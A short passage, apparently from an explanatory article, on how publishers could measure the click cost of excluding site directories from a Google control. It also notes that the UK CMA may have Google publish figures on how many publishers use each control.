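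Because the setting works by directory, larger sites could run a better test. A publisher with twenty similar sections could exclude ten at random for two months and compare total clicks from Google between the two groups. This would measure the clicks one site loses by refusing while its competitors stay in, but not the effect of many sites refusing together.

The first broad figures on how many publishers use each control may come from the UK. Google must include this data in its compliance reports to the CMA, and the CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or a version without confidential details.
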